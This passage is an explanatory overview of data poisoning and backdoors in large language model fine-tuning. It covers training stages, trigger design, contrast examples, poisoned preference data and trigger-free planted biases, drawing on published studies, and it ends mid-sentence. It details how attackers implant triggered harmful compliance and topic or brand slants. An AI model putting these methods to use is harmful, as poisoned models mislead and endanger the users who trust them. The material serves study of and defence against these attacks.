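# Data poisoning and backdoors in the fine-tuning of large models

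## How large models are trained, and the basic terms of poisoning

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The result may be a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when a particular signal appears in the input, or a bias in its ordinary answers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, can be poisoned at several points because developers train them in stages and use different data for each. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, by its developer or by someone who adapts it.

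### The stages of training

Most leading developers keep their training data private, so the clearest view of a current training recipe comes from fully open projects, which publish their data and code along with the finished model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that training adjusts. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 16 billion. Both recipes have the same four stages. The amounts below are in tokens (words or pieces of words) for pretraining and in examples for the other stages.

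| Stage | One training example | Olmo 3 Think (Ettinger and colleagues) | Instella-MoE (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A stretch of text from a web page, paper or code file | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A prompt and an answer to imitate | About 2.27 million | About 2.9 million |
| Preference tuning | A prompt with a better and a worse answer | 200,000 | 150,000 |
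| Reinforcement learning | A prompt and a way to score answers | About 105,000 | 29,800 |

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. Formally, it minimises the average of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over all positions t in the text. Developers can use trillions of tokens because the text doesn't need to be labelled. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, this stage gives a model most of its knowledge and its general language ability. Both recipes in the table then continue with about 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected text, heavy in mathematics and code. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked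 reasoning in that text, so pretraining and the later stages are less distinct than they appear in the table.

Everything after that is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as training the model on pairs of prompt and response with the same next-token objective as pretraining. A typical Olmo 3 example is a mathematics problem followed by a long chain of reasoning and a final answer, and the model learns to produce similar text when given a similar problem. At this stage, the model also learns to answer requests instead of merely continuing them. Some behaviors are learned from a small part of the data. Of the 2.27 million examples for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, roughly 90,000 come from safety collections, and 290 concern the model's own identity.

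In preference tuning, each example holds one prompt and two answers, and training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method in both recipes, does this directly from the pairs. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model on answers that people have ranked, then tune the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly (*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, 2026). The pairs need not come from people. Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. Their own model got worse when they fine-tuned it on the stronger model's answers alone, but improved when they paired the same sort of answers with bad ones. So the model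 learns much of what it does from the label that marks which answer is preferred, and an attacker could in principle poison a pair by swapping the labels without changing the text.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a checking program or a second model scores them, and the update favours those that scored above the group's average. Suppose the model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so under the rule in Olmo 3 each right answer counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Ettinger and colleagues use this stage for mathematics, coding, precise instruction-following and general chat, while Liu and colleagues use it only for instruction-following. The training set contains no answers for the model to copy, so an attacker would have to tamper with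 the prompts or the scoring.

The order of the training stages is a convention, and developers can change it. For its largest model, the K2-Horizon team ran reinforcement learning on five separate copies, each for a different kind of work, then merged the copies and did supervised fine-tuning last. The supervised fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens, compared with 15.1 trillion in pretraining. Fine-tuning datasets are small compared with pretraining datasets, but at a large developer they can still contain far more text than any team could read.

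### Why most organisations adapt a model

Pretraining costs far more than fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips to produce their first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, at a cost they put at $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went to the base model and nine to post-training, but the difference in cost between individual runs is larger than those figures suggest. One supervised fine-tuning run used 256 chips for 36 hours, which comes to about $18,000 at their price of $2 per chip-hour, compared with nearly $2 million for the main pretraining run.

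An organisation that wants a model for its own contracts or customer messages has little reason to pay for pretraining again. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, reports that a wide range of applications are commonly built on a small number of foundation models. Some developers release the weights for anyone to modify, while others host the model and let customers send fine-tuning data through an interface. In both cases, a flaw in one foundation model can reach many products whose makers never saw the model's training data.

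Fine-tuning with adapters takes even fewer resources. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that is trained while the original model stays unchanged. The best-known type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Much of a language model consists of large matrices of numbers. LoRA freezes a d × k matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k). The layer then uses W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many.

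The resulting file is small enough to share on its own. A user can load it beside the base model or add BA to W permanently. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes open sharing of LoRA adapters as commonplace and says a downloaded adapter may itself carry a backdoor. An adapter's small size reduces the compute needed to train it more than it reduces the harm it can do.

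### The terms, with an example

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on 10,000 past conversations to answer customers' questions, and someone slips in 50 doctored conversations. This is data poisoning, with a poison count of 50 and a poison share of 0.5 percent.

If the bank's model handles refund requests properly but approves any refund when the message contains a certain odd phrase, it has a backdoor, and the phrase is the trigger. Li and colleagues describe other triggers, including long text templates, topics, cues that work across languages and patterns in the numerical vectors that represent the input, and they suggest thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern. The security organisation OWASP notes in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* that a backdoor is hard to find by testing because the model's behaviour may stay unchanged until the trigger appears.

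If instead the model steers every customer who asks about insurance towards one company, the attacker has planted a bias. The bias appears in answers to ordinary questions about insurance, without a secret signal, so anyone who thinks to ask can observe it, although a mild preference may be mistaken for a legitimate opinion.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If a tester sends 200 refund requests containing the trigger phrase and the model wrongly approves 180, the rate is 90 percent. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. If it replies properly to 970 of 1,000 ordinary messages, its clean accuracy is 97 percent. An attacker needs both to be high, because a model that approved every refund would have a 100 percent attack success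 rate but the bank would quickly notice. For a planted bias, attack success rate is measured on the targeted questions, such as those about insurance. Li and colleagues warn that definitions and measures vary between studies, so success rates from different studies are hard to compare without knowing what each one counted.

### What poisoning is not

Prompt injection happens while the model is in use. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model acts on them. Vassilev and colleagues attribute many such weaknesses to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Prompt injection does not change the model's weights. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, similarly distinguishes instruction tuning, which changes the weights, from learning from examples in the prompt, which does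 not. Removing the hostile page ends its influence on new conversations, whereas a poisoned model carries its planted behaviour into every conversation until someone repairs or replaces it.

Sources differ on what counts as data poisoning. OWASP includes tampering with "embedding data", text converted into numerical vectors, and its example scenarios include prompt injection as a way to bias a model's output. It is useful to distinguish prompt injection from poisoning because deleting a bad document from a search index stops the document from reaching the model through search, but doesn't repair a model already trained on it. The same hostile text can be used for both if a developer later collects it and trains on it.

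Direct weight editing changes a model without altering its training set. BadEdit, a 2024 method, adds a backdoor as one more association stored in the model, rewriting selected layers so that the trigger leads to the attacker's output. It needed only about 15 samples and worked on models up to Llama-2-13B, an open model from 2023. When Li and colleagues tested weight editing on newer open models, attacks that had succeeded on the older ones were much less effective. The attacker also needs access to the weights, which someone who can only contribute training examples does not have.

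A model's owner may also fine-tune it on purpose to remove its refusals of harmful requests, which Vassilev and colleagues call fine-tuning circumvention. The technique may look identical to poisoning, even in the examples used, but the person who runs the training intends the outcome, whereas in poisoning that person is usually the victim. Refusals can also weaken without an attacker. Li and colleagues found that entirely harmless fine-tuning examples can compromise a model's safety training. Weaker refusals after fine-tuning are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of poisoning.

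### What the attacker can do

How alarming an experiment is depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do. The weakest attacker of interest can only add or alter a few examples in a dataset that someone else assembles. This attacker does not choose the other examples or the training settings, cannot inspect the weights, and has to get past any filtering the victim does. Li and colleagues find this to be the most common assumption in current research. An attacker in this position who knows the victim's task, training set-up and defences can design better examples than one who is guessing.

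Poisoning is much easier for an attacker who controls the whole dataset. A contractor who delivers a finished training set could choose what share of it to poison and add well-made clean examples to keep ordinary performance high. A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service has similar freedom over the data, but the service controls the weights and the training procedure. Making a less restricted model only for private use is deliberate misuse, but if the customer offers the model to others as trustworthy, those users face a planted backdoor.

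The supplier of a starting model or an adapter can do more than either, because the supplier controls the weights and can use any data, any training objective or direct editing before release. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning. The victim may overwrite what the supplier planted by training the model further, but some attacks exploit this further training. Li and colleagues describe finetuning-activated backdoors, in which the released model appears normal and the planted behaviour emerges only after the victim fine-tunes it on their own harmless data. Its inventors tested this design on models of no more than 3 billion parameters, and its success rate fell sharply when the victim's task conflicted with the planted behaviour.

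## How fine-tuning implants a backdoor

An attacker who can only contribute examples relies on the victim's own training run to change the model's weights. Training on those examples implants the backdoor by the same procedure that teaches the model everything else in the dataset.

### The training loss

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, describe the training set as a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Written out in those two parts, the total loss is

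L(θ) = Σ_clean ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + Σ_poisoned ℓ(f_θ(x′), y*)

Here θ is the model's weights, and f_θ(x) is its output on a prompt x. The normal answer is y, x′ is a prompt that contains the trigger, and y* is the answer the attacker wants. The loss on one example is ℓ, which for a language model is the sum of −log p over the tokens in the answer, where p is the probability the model gives each token. The victim's software computes a single sum over the whole dataset and has no record of which examples are poisoned.

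Lowering one part of the loss raises the other only if the model treats triggered and untriggered prompts alike. Suppose a dataset has 950 questions without the trigger, answered in English, and 50 with it, answered in German, and treat the choice of language as one prediction. A model that ignores the trigger minimizes its loss by giving German a probability of 5 percent on every question. Its total loss (with natural logarithms) is about 199, of which about 150 comes from the 50 German examples. A model that gives German 99 percent when the trigger is present and 1 percent when it is absent has a lower loss on both groups, for a total of about 10.

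Training reaches that solution in small steps. An update on a poisoned example makes German more likely for that prompt and, because the prompt resembles ordinary questions, slightly more likely for those too. Updates on clean examples then make German less likely again when the trigger is missing. They don't counteract changes that make German more likely only when the trigger is present, so those changes accumulate. This simplified account explains why a backdoor needs no special training method, since a model learns to answer French questions in French in much the same way.

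### Why contrast examples make a backdoor narrow

Relying on any feature that separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones will lower the loss. If all 50 German answers were about cooking, the model might learn to answer every cooking question in German, whether or not the trigger appeared. The attacker can prevent this by including each poisoned request a second time, without the trigger and with its normal answer. The two prompts then differ only in the trigger, so the topic can't account for the different answers.

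Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used a looser version of this design. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed the request. Each dataset held equal numbers of triggered requests with harmful answers and untriggered requests with refusals. Both groups drew on the same pool of harmful questions, but a question in one group did not have to appear in the other. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96 percent of triggered requests and refused all the untriggered ones. Without the refusal examples, the harmful answers would probably have made the model more likely to comply even when the trigger was absent, and ordinary safety testing might have caught that.

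The contrast examples are correct answers to genuine requests, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time will find nothing wrong. The attacker may not have to supply them if the victim's dataset already contains similar requests with normal answers.

A model can fit the paired examples equally well by reacting only to the exact trigger phrase, to one word of it, or to any odd phrase at the end of a prompt. Souly and colleagues therefore report a third measure, near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a similar but different trigger. The model described above scored 93 percent.

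### A worked example

Suppose someone wants a model to switch to German when a question ends with the code phrase "seven paper lanterns". They fine-tune it on 1,000 examples:

- 900 ordinary English questions with English answers
- 50 further English questions with English answers
- the same 50 questions with the phrase added and the answers translated into German

The poison count is 50 and the poison share is 5 percent. A tester then writes 200 new prompts of each of three kinds.

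| Test prompts | Intended language | Result | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with the code phrase | German | 184 in German | Attack success rate: 92% |
| 200 with no added phrase | English | 199 in English | Clean accuracy: 99.5% |
| 200 with "six paper candles" | English | 178 in English | Near-trigger accuracy: 89% |

The 22 German answers in the last row mean the model has learned something broader than the exact phrase, perhaps a reaction to "paper". Another model could match the first two scores but have a near-trigger accuracy of only 30 percent. That would be a poor backdoor for the attacker, because a tester who tried a few odd phrases would soon get an answer in German. Clean accuracy would not reveal the difference, since ordinary questions rarely end in odd phrases.

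Samples of 200 are also fairly small. The margin of error on the 92 percent is about 4 points either way. A model that misfired on one ordinary prompt in a thousand would have roughly an 82 percent chance of showing no misfires in 200 prompts.

Souly and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They added a trigger to some questions and replaced the answers with German translations that the model itself had produced. The attack success rate passed 80 percent with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. They had first used a language switch in their pretraining experiments because its success is easy to measure objectively and depends little on the model's capability. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses similar harmless behaviours, including switches to French or German, answers in capital letters and a fixed sentence, each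 triggered by three random words.

A model can learn a broader trigger than the one its trainer chose. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, which its developers deliberately trained to switch from English to French after a three-word Latin phrase. The phrase worked 98.9 percent of the time. Four of the five other word orders worked about 96 percent of the time, and the fifth, a full reversal, worked 70 percent of the time.

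Gaperon offers a rare look at a working trigger, though its developers planted the phrase during pretraining, so findings from this model may not carry over fully to fine-tuning. Kulumba and colleagues found that early layers combine the pieces of the phrase into a signal at the last position in the prompt. The signal is present through most of the middle and later layers, and the switch to French depends on it, but classifiers trained to recognise French still label the text as English there. The last layer then turns the signal into French words.

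*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that respond to the trigger with those that normally encode the output language. In Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, three to six of the top ten heads were the same, far more than expected by chance. This suggests that training mostly connects a new cue to an ability the model already has, which may partly explain why a language switch takes so few examples to learn. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components.

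### Kinds of trigger

In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of trigger under the same set-up. They poisoned about 1 percent of the training data and used LoRA-type fine-tuning on four models with about 7 billion parameters each. In one task, the attacker wanted the model to respond to instructions with a fixed sentence, and in another, to assign news articles to the wrong category. The ranges below run from the least to the most affected model.

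| Trigger | Attack success rate, instructions | Attack success rate, news |
|---|---|---|
| One rare token | 0–1% | 59–98% |
| Two words that must occur together | 86–92% | 56–98% |
| Sentence structure | 97–100% | 99–100% |
| Fixed opening phrase | 98–99% | 99–100% |
| Emotional style | 99–100% | 98–100% |

**Rare strings.** The earliest poisoning attacks on language models inserted specific words or characters, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025). A rare string hardly ever occurs in clean examples, so under the loss above they do little to oppose the association. The near-zero result in the table is therefore surprising. Liu and colleagues inserted one short token at a random place in the instruction, and they attribute the failure to their training and decoding settings. Rare strings can still work, since Souly and colleagues succeeded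 with a rare three-word phrase and far fewer poisoned examples.

A whole instruction can serve as the trigger for a backdoor. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) changed only the instructions in four classification datasets, leaving the texts and their correct labels as they were. Such an attack works if the altered instruction appears only on examples whose true label is the one the attacker wants, such as favourable film reviews. The model can then lower its loss by linking the instruction to the label without using the review. On Flan-T5, an instruction-following model from Google, the best version had an average attack success rate of 95 percent, compared with 46 percent for the best attack that altered the texts instead. Even an irrelevant instruction about applying for a PhD averaged 80 percent.

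These triggers did not have to match exactly either. In a test with encoded instructions, Xu and colleagues found that the first 10 percent of the instruction could still set off the backdoor. They also found that Llama 2 70B was harder to poison after its developer had tuned it on human feedback, with the attack's success rate on a hate-speech task falling from 83 to 46 percent. All of these models are now old, but the fixed opening phrases in the 2026 comparison are a related kind of trigger, and they worked almost every time on a newer model, Qwen2.5, as well as on older ones.

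**Several triggers together.** A trigger with two parts is less likely to appear by accident. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, put one common word in the instruction and another in the text to be processed. A model trained only on clean and fully triggered examples may react to either word alone, so they added a third term to the loss:

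L(θ) = L_clean + L_both words + L_one word, normal answer

A trigger of n words, each with a fixed place in the prompt, has 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete combinations that the model must learn to ignore. A two-word trigger has only two, but Huang and colleagues considered seven kinds of contrast example, because both words might also appear in one part of the prompt or in each other's places. By default, they used as many examples of each kind as poisoned examples. With 3 percent poisoned examples, LLaMA-7B produced the attacker's answer on every test input containing the full trigger, and on fewer than 2.06 percent of those containing an incomplete one. Their attacker controlled the whole dataset and the training run, so someone who can add only a few examples might not get such a precise result. In the 2026 comparison, the two-word trigger was less reliable than most of the others.

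The condition that activates a backdoor can be something other than the words in the input. Wen and colleagues used input length as the trigger, with as few as 90 poisoned examples, and also built a backdoor that required both a length condition and a text trigger. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026), the condition is the number of turns in the conversation, optionally combined with something in the user's message. Triggers of this kind can activate without the attacker's help, because ordinary conversations get longer as they continue. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work that uses small strings spread over a conversation as the trigger.

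Liu and colleagues used emotional tone as the trigger for their attack. They had a language model rewrite ordinary requests in an emotional tone, such as an angry or humble one, while keeping the task the same. No word or sentence pattern appeared in all the rewritten requests. When they removed the emotion from test prompts but kept the meaning, the attack success rate fell to zero.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the model was only reacting to capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji. Removing these from emotional prompts left the average success rate at 93 percent, so the backdoor does not depend on them. But adding all three to neutral prompts activated it 45 percent of the time on average, and 66 percent of the time on Qwen2.5. They describe these surface features as by-products of emotional expression, which seems too strong given those figures. If these prompts count as near-triggers,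 near-trigger accuracy is only about 55 percent. The trigger is hard to find by searching for a suspicious string, but it is broad enough that an honest user writing in anger could activate it.

The damage to normal behaviour was mostly small. On news articles, the emotional attack changed clean accuracy by no more than about 1 point for three of the four models, but lowered it from 95.3 to 90.2 percent on Mistral. For instructions, "clean accuracy" in this study is the share of answers that closely resemble a reference text. It was only about 18 percent on Llama 2 even without poisoning, so it is useful only for comparing models.

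None of these rankings is likely to hold for every model. Earlier work reported that backdoors meant to carry over from one language to another were nearly perfect on larger models, but Li and colleagues found that such backdoors failed completely on the models they tested, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters.

### Poisoned preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, poisoned data must first influence the reward model and then, through its scores, the language model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested whether a backdoor could survive both steps. They assumed an attacker who is paid to write prompts and rank answers. The attacker writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger to each, and marks the more harmful of two answers as better.

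A reward model r gives a score to an answer x for a prompt p. Training minimises

−log σ( r(p, x_chosen) − r(p, x_rejected) )

where σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. On ordinary prompts the safe answer is the chosen one, and on the attacker's prompts the harmful answer is. As in supervised fine-tuning, the reward model can satisfy both groups by letting the trigger reverse its preference.

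Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on a public dataset of harmlessness ratings from Anthropic, adding the trigger to some conversations and swapping the labels. They measured how often the reward model scored the safe answer higher:

| Poison share | Ordinary prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |

These figures are for a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and a 13-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. A developer who checked the reward model only on ordinary prompts would have seen no damage.

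The second step, reinforcement learning, was much harder for the attacker. The attacker's prompts are still in the set, but the language model now writes the answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker controls neither. Training can reward harmful answers only if the model happens to write some. When 0.5 percent of the data is poisoned, few prompts contain the trigger, and the reward model scores harmful answers only slightly higher than harmless ones. Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters acquired the backdoor only when about 5 percent of the data was poisoned. A share of 3 percent was enough when the reinforcement learning ran for two passes over the data, or when the attack covered a single harmful topic.

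Five percent is a lot for one dishonest annotator, and Rando and Tramèr say it may be impractical. Their set-up also helped the attacker, because the same person wrote each prompt and ranked its answers, nobody checked the labels, and both training steps used the same prompts.

When the attack succeeded, it also worked on kinds of harmful requests that were not in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not produce such a general backdoor, and Rando and Tramèr attributed the generalisation to reinforcement learning. Later results from Souly and colleagues make that conclusion doubtful as a general rule. Their experiments used only supervised fine-tuning and removed training questions that resembled the test questions, but still produced a backdoor that worked on nearly all the harmful requests tested. The two studies used different models and data, so their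 results do not directly contradict each other.

New tests are needed before applying the 5 percent figure to current training recipes. Both open recipes described earlier use direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, so a swapped pair acts directly on the language model. This removes one of the two obstacles that Rando and Tramèr found. Souly and colleagues cite PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark by Fu and colleagues, as showing that backdoor attacks are feasible in preference tuning, including with direct preference optimisation.

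## Planting a bias or false belief without a secret trigger

A planted bias, like the bank model's preference for one insurer, affects anyone who asks about the subject, so an attacker who wants to influence ordinary users has little reason to make it depend on a secret phrase. The bias can change what a model prefers, recommends or believes, where "believes" means only that the model regularly presents a claim as true.

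### What counts as planted

The definition requires that someone added examples to the training data to produce the slant, and that the slant reaches users who don't know about it.

Suppose a shopping assistant recommends one brand of running shoe in 60 percent of its answers. This alone doesn't show that someone planted a bias. Web text mentions some brands far more often than others, so a model trained on clean data might recommend the same brand 50 percent of the time. If the shoe company paid a data supplier to slip flattering reviews into the training data, the extra 10 points are a planted bias, which later reinforcement learning can strengthen. If the retailer that trains the assistant added the reviews to sell its own stock, this isn't data poisoning, although its customers may have grounds to complain.

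A slanted view of a politician is harder to judge because people don't agree on what is neutral. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) measured the tone of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, before attacking it. On 200 questions about Joe Biden, 82.5 percent of its answers were positive and none were negative. An attack that made a fifth of them negative might bring the model closer to some readers' idea of balance. It would still plant a bias, because the definition depends on who caused the slant, not on how far it is from neutral.

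A false medical fact can at least be checked against a right answer. If someone adds examples with a wrong drug dose so that the model will repeat it, this is a planted false belief. If the wrong dose came from a misprint in a textbook, it is an honest error. The training examples and the model's answers could be identical in both cases, with the same danger to patients. The weights hold no record of anyone's intention, so distinguishing the cases requires knowing the history of the data.

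A planted bias is hard to distinguish from a backdoor when it is confined to one topic. Yan and colleagues call their attack a backdoor triggered by discussion of Biden, but concede in a footnote that it is strictly a targeted poisoning attack. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, also class it as a backdoor, and reserve their trigger-free category for attacks that weaken a model's refusals in general. A more practical test is whether honest users will set off the behaviour in normal use, as many would if the trigger were a question about a president but hardly any would if it were three random words at the end of a question.

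### Cognitive biases are a different matter

Psychologists use "bias" for systematic errors of judgement. In anchoring, an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates towards it. In framing, people prefer a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent mortality rate, although the two are the same. Language models show similar patterns even when no attacker has tampered with them.

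Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked which training stage these patterns come from. They scored models on 32 biases by comparing answers to paired prompts. For anchoring, one prompt asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should exceed 74 percent. The score is the difference between the average answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination.

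Models with the same pretrained base had more similar scores than models fine-tuned on the same instruction dataset, which suggests that fine-tuning was not the main source. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is perfect and random groups got 0.014, grouping by base model got 0.104 and grouping by instruction data got 0.028. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

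All of these scores are low, so the groups overlap considerably. Fine-tuning also changed individual biases substantially. One test measures the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Instruction tuning raised T5's score on it from −0.03 to 0.50 and lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. Earlier work by the same group had found that instruction tuning usually amplifies such biases. The two findings are compatible if the base model largely determines the pattern of biases and fine-tuning determines its strength. In this study, "pretraining" also covers architecture and size, since the two base models differ in both as well as in their training text.

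Nobody designed these instruction datasets to plant a bias, so the experiment can't show whether an attacker could plant one. But the result means that an anchoring effect in a fine-tuned model is poor evidence that someone tampered with the fine-tuning data.

### Slanting a phrase or a topic

The first experiments on deliberately planted biases used models that are now obsolete, but later studies still build on their designs. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model treat any text that mentioned a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", as favourable. They fine-tuned versions of T5 on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets for judging sentiment or toxicity, and spread 100 poisoned examples over five of the datasets, so roughly 2 percent of the training data was poisoned.

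Wan and colleagues tested the models on 13 other classification tasks, using negative texts with the phrase inserted. When the poisoned examples carried false labels, the model misclassified 92.8 percent of these texts as positive. When every label was correct, it misclassified 55.6 percent, and using 400 correctly labelled examples raised the figure to 77.6 percent. Their abstract emphasises negative polarity, but almost all of these experiments trained models to associate the phrase with positive sentiment. Their one test in the negative direction reached 81 percent.

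Correct labels can mislead a model because training responds most to examples that the model gets wrong. Take a simple classifier that gives each phrase a weight. A text labelled positive raises the weight of phrase T in proportion to

x_T · (1 − p)

where x_T is the number of times the phrase appears and p is the probability of "positive" that the classifier already assigns. A glowing review that mentions the phrase once, with p = 0.95, gives a push of 0.05. A lukewarm but still positive review that mentions it three times, with p = 0.4, gives a push of 1.8, which is 36 times as large. Wan and colleagues searched existing datasets for texts of the second kind, and used a language model to estimate p.

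They also tried to make a model's output collapse on any task when the phrase appeared, and the effect spread much further when the poisoned examples covered more training tasks. With 756 poisoned examples from two training tasks, accuracy on new tasks fell by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1-point drop for an unpoisoned model given the same altered inputs. When the same number of examples was spread over 36 tasks, accuracy fell by at least 42.9 points.

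A model that mislabels an insult to James Bond may still write a balanced essay about the films. Yan and colleagues attacked open-ended answers of that sort. They had ChatGPT write questions about a topic and had an older OpenAI model answer each one with an added instruction to be subtly negative. They then deleted the instruction and put the questions and answers into Alpaca's training set of 52,000 examples. If p is the deleted instruction and x ⊕ p is a question with p attached, the goal is a model M such that

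M(x) = a response to x ⊕ p, if x concerns the topic
M(x) = a response to x, otherwise

The table gives the share of negative answers when 520 examples, or 1 percent, were poisoned. The last column shows results for the older OpenAI model when it was given the instruction explicitly, as a rough upper limit.

| Topic | Clean Alpaca | Poisoned Alpaca | OpenAI model, told openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 44% |
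| OpenAI | 6% | 72% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% | 34% |

The ceiling is well below 100 percent partly because some questions ask for plain facts, which leave no room for a slant. The poisoned model came close to that ceiling, so it had learned nearly everything the examples could teach. Far fewer examples produced much of the effect. With 26 examples, negative answers about Biden rose to 26 percent, and with 52 they rose to 40 percent, which a test of 200 questions can't reliably distinguish from 44.5 percent. Answers on comparison topics barely changed.

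Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was harder to slant because the pretraining text contains much more discussion of it than of OpenAI. Another, simpler explanation is that Alpaca had a weaker slant to copy, because the model that wrote the poisoned answers was much less negative about abortion (last column).

The attack did lower the average quality rating that GPT-4 gave the answers about Biden, from 7.3 to 5.3 on a scale of 1 to 10. Yan and colleagues read some of the answers and judged the bias hard for people to spot without consulting other sources, but they did not test this with readers.

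### Names and brands

An attacker can also promote names and brands through preference tuning. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tested this attack on 22 open models. They altered 3 percent of a public preference dataset, rewriting the preferred answer in each poisoned pair to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They measured how much more often the trained model mentioned the target than a model trained on clean data did.

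Averaged over the four targets, the increase ranged from 0.67 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Results also varied widely within a single model. After attacks of the same size and design, Llama-2-7B mentioned Trump 95.9 points more often but Tesla only 4.3 points more often. A developer who tested a model's resistance with one brand would therefore learn little about its resistance with another.

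However, PoisonBench is often a poor guide to trigger-free bias, because Fu and colleagues appended a short sentence to every poisoned prompt and used it again in testing. The sentence is an ordinary request for an opinion, which honest users might well write, so the attack lies between a bias and a backdoor. Replacing it with an out-of-place phrase made the attack much stronger. For Tesla on Llama-3-8B, the increase went from 5.6 points to between 84.5 and 96.6, depending on the phrase. The ordinary sentence was probably less effective because, unlike a rare phrase, it resembles wording in the clean examples, and a bias that has to work on everyday questions has the same problem.

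Fu and colleagues also found that the frequency of mentions grew roughly exponentially with the poison share. In their fitted equation for Tesla on Llama-3-8B, each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the frequency by about four. This can only hold at low poison shares, because a model can mention Tesla in at most 100% of its answers.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) includes a test closer to a pure planted bias. It used direct preference optimisation with 10 percent poisoned pairs to make models express a negative stance on AI whenever the subject came up, even if the user had not asked for an opinion. To check what the models had learned, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers in each pair:

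m(x) = log p(y_chosen | x) − log p(y_rejected | x)

A positive value means that the model favours the attacker's answer. The models learned this preference, but it only partly affected the answers they wrote for new prompts. This is plausible because training can make a slanted answer more likely than the competing answer while both remain less likely than some third answer.

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of trigger-free poisoning so far, and it targets a whole task, such as writing a poem from a title. Sun and colleagues mixed 10 poisoned examples of that task with 1,000 clean examples from 20 other tasks. Each poisoned poem contained a target chosen by the attacker, either a fixed item, such as a particular country, or any member of a category, such as years. They then asked 12 open models fine-tuned on this mix, with 2 to 32 billion parameters,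 for 500 new poems.

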